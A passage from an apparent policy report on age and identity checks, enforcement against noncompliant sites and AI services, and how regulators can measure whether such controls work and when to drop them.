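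Identity records also put everyone who hands them over at risk. Masnick reported in September 2026 that a breach at a verification company had exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) finds that 16 US states explicitly require government identification as a way to prove age, and warns that this can discourage adults from lawful expression. Governments may then try to stop people from evading the checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that some lawmakers are discussing bans on VPNs, which many employees use to reach their company's network.

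AI companies could lose customers in the same way. The risk is greatest for image generators, because a user who dislikes an identity check can download an open model. A business that relies on a leading model for programming has fewer alternatives and less reason to hide its name. Regulators should therefore limit identity checks to abilities that are both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere, and forbid companies to keep the documents after the check.

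Regulators should also pursue the rivals that gain from ignoring the rule. By July 2026, Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of the sites had added age checks or blocked British users. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make sites without checks harder to find. In Ofcom's tests of general pornography searches, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

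### Measuring results and dropping controls

The number of takedowns can rise because enforcement is working or because offenders are opening more sites. The following measures are closer to what the public cares about, but each can also be misleading.

| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Count visits to the whole trade, including mirrors and rivals | VPN users appear to be in another country |
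| Price | Buy the same product every month | Cheaper or better AI changes prices too |
| Time offline | Test each service automatically every hour | A site can be online but unable to take payment |
| Victims | Repeat an anonymous survey, and compare it with reports to police and helplines | Reports can rise because more victims trust the police |

The regulator needs several months of these figures before it acts, and a comparison group afterwards. Brown and colleagues could estimate the effect of the American laws because states adopted them at different times. A regulator could similarly pick half of the known nudify services at random to face payment complaints first. Customers may move from that half to the other, which would exaggerate the difference between them, so the regulator must also track the total across both.

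A regulator should decide in advance what result would make it drop a control. For a campaign to cut off payments or block sites, it might require a clear fall in the whole trade within six months, counting any trade that moves elsewhere. If only the targeted sites shrink, it should first extend the control to their replacements. If the whole trade still doesn't fall, or another control achieves as much with less harm to honest users, it should drop the control. It can check that decision by suspending the control in one region or for one group of services and seeing whether harm increases there.

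This test doesn't suit controls against rare disasters. A DNA company might screen orders for 20 years without receiving one from a terrorist, and its record would look the same whether the screening was excellent or useless. The regulator should send the company disguised test orders instead, and replace the screening method if too many get through.
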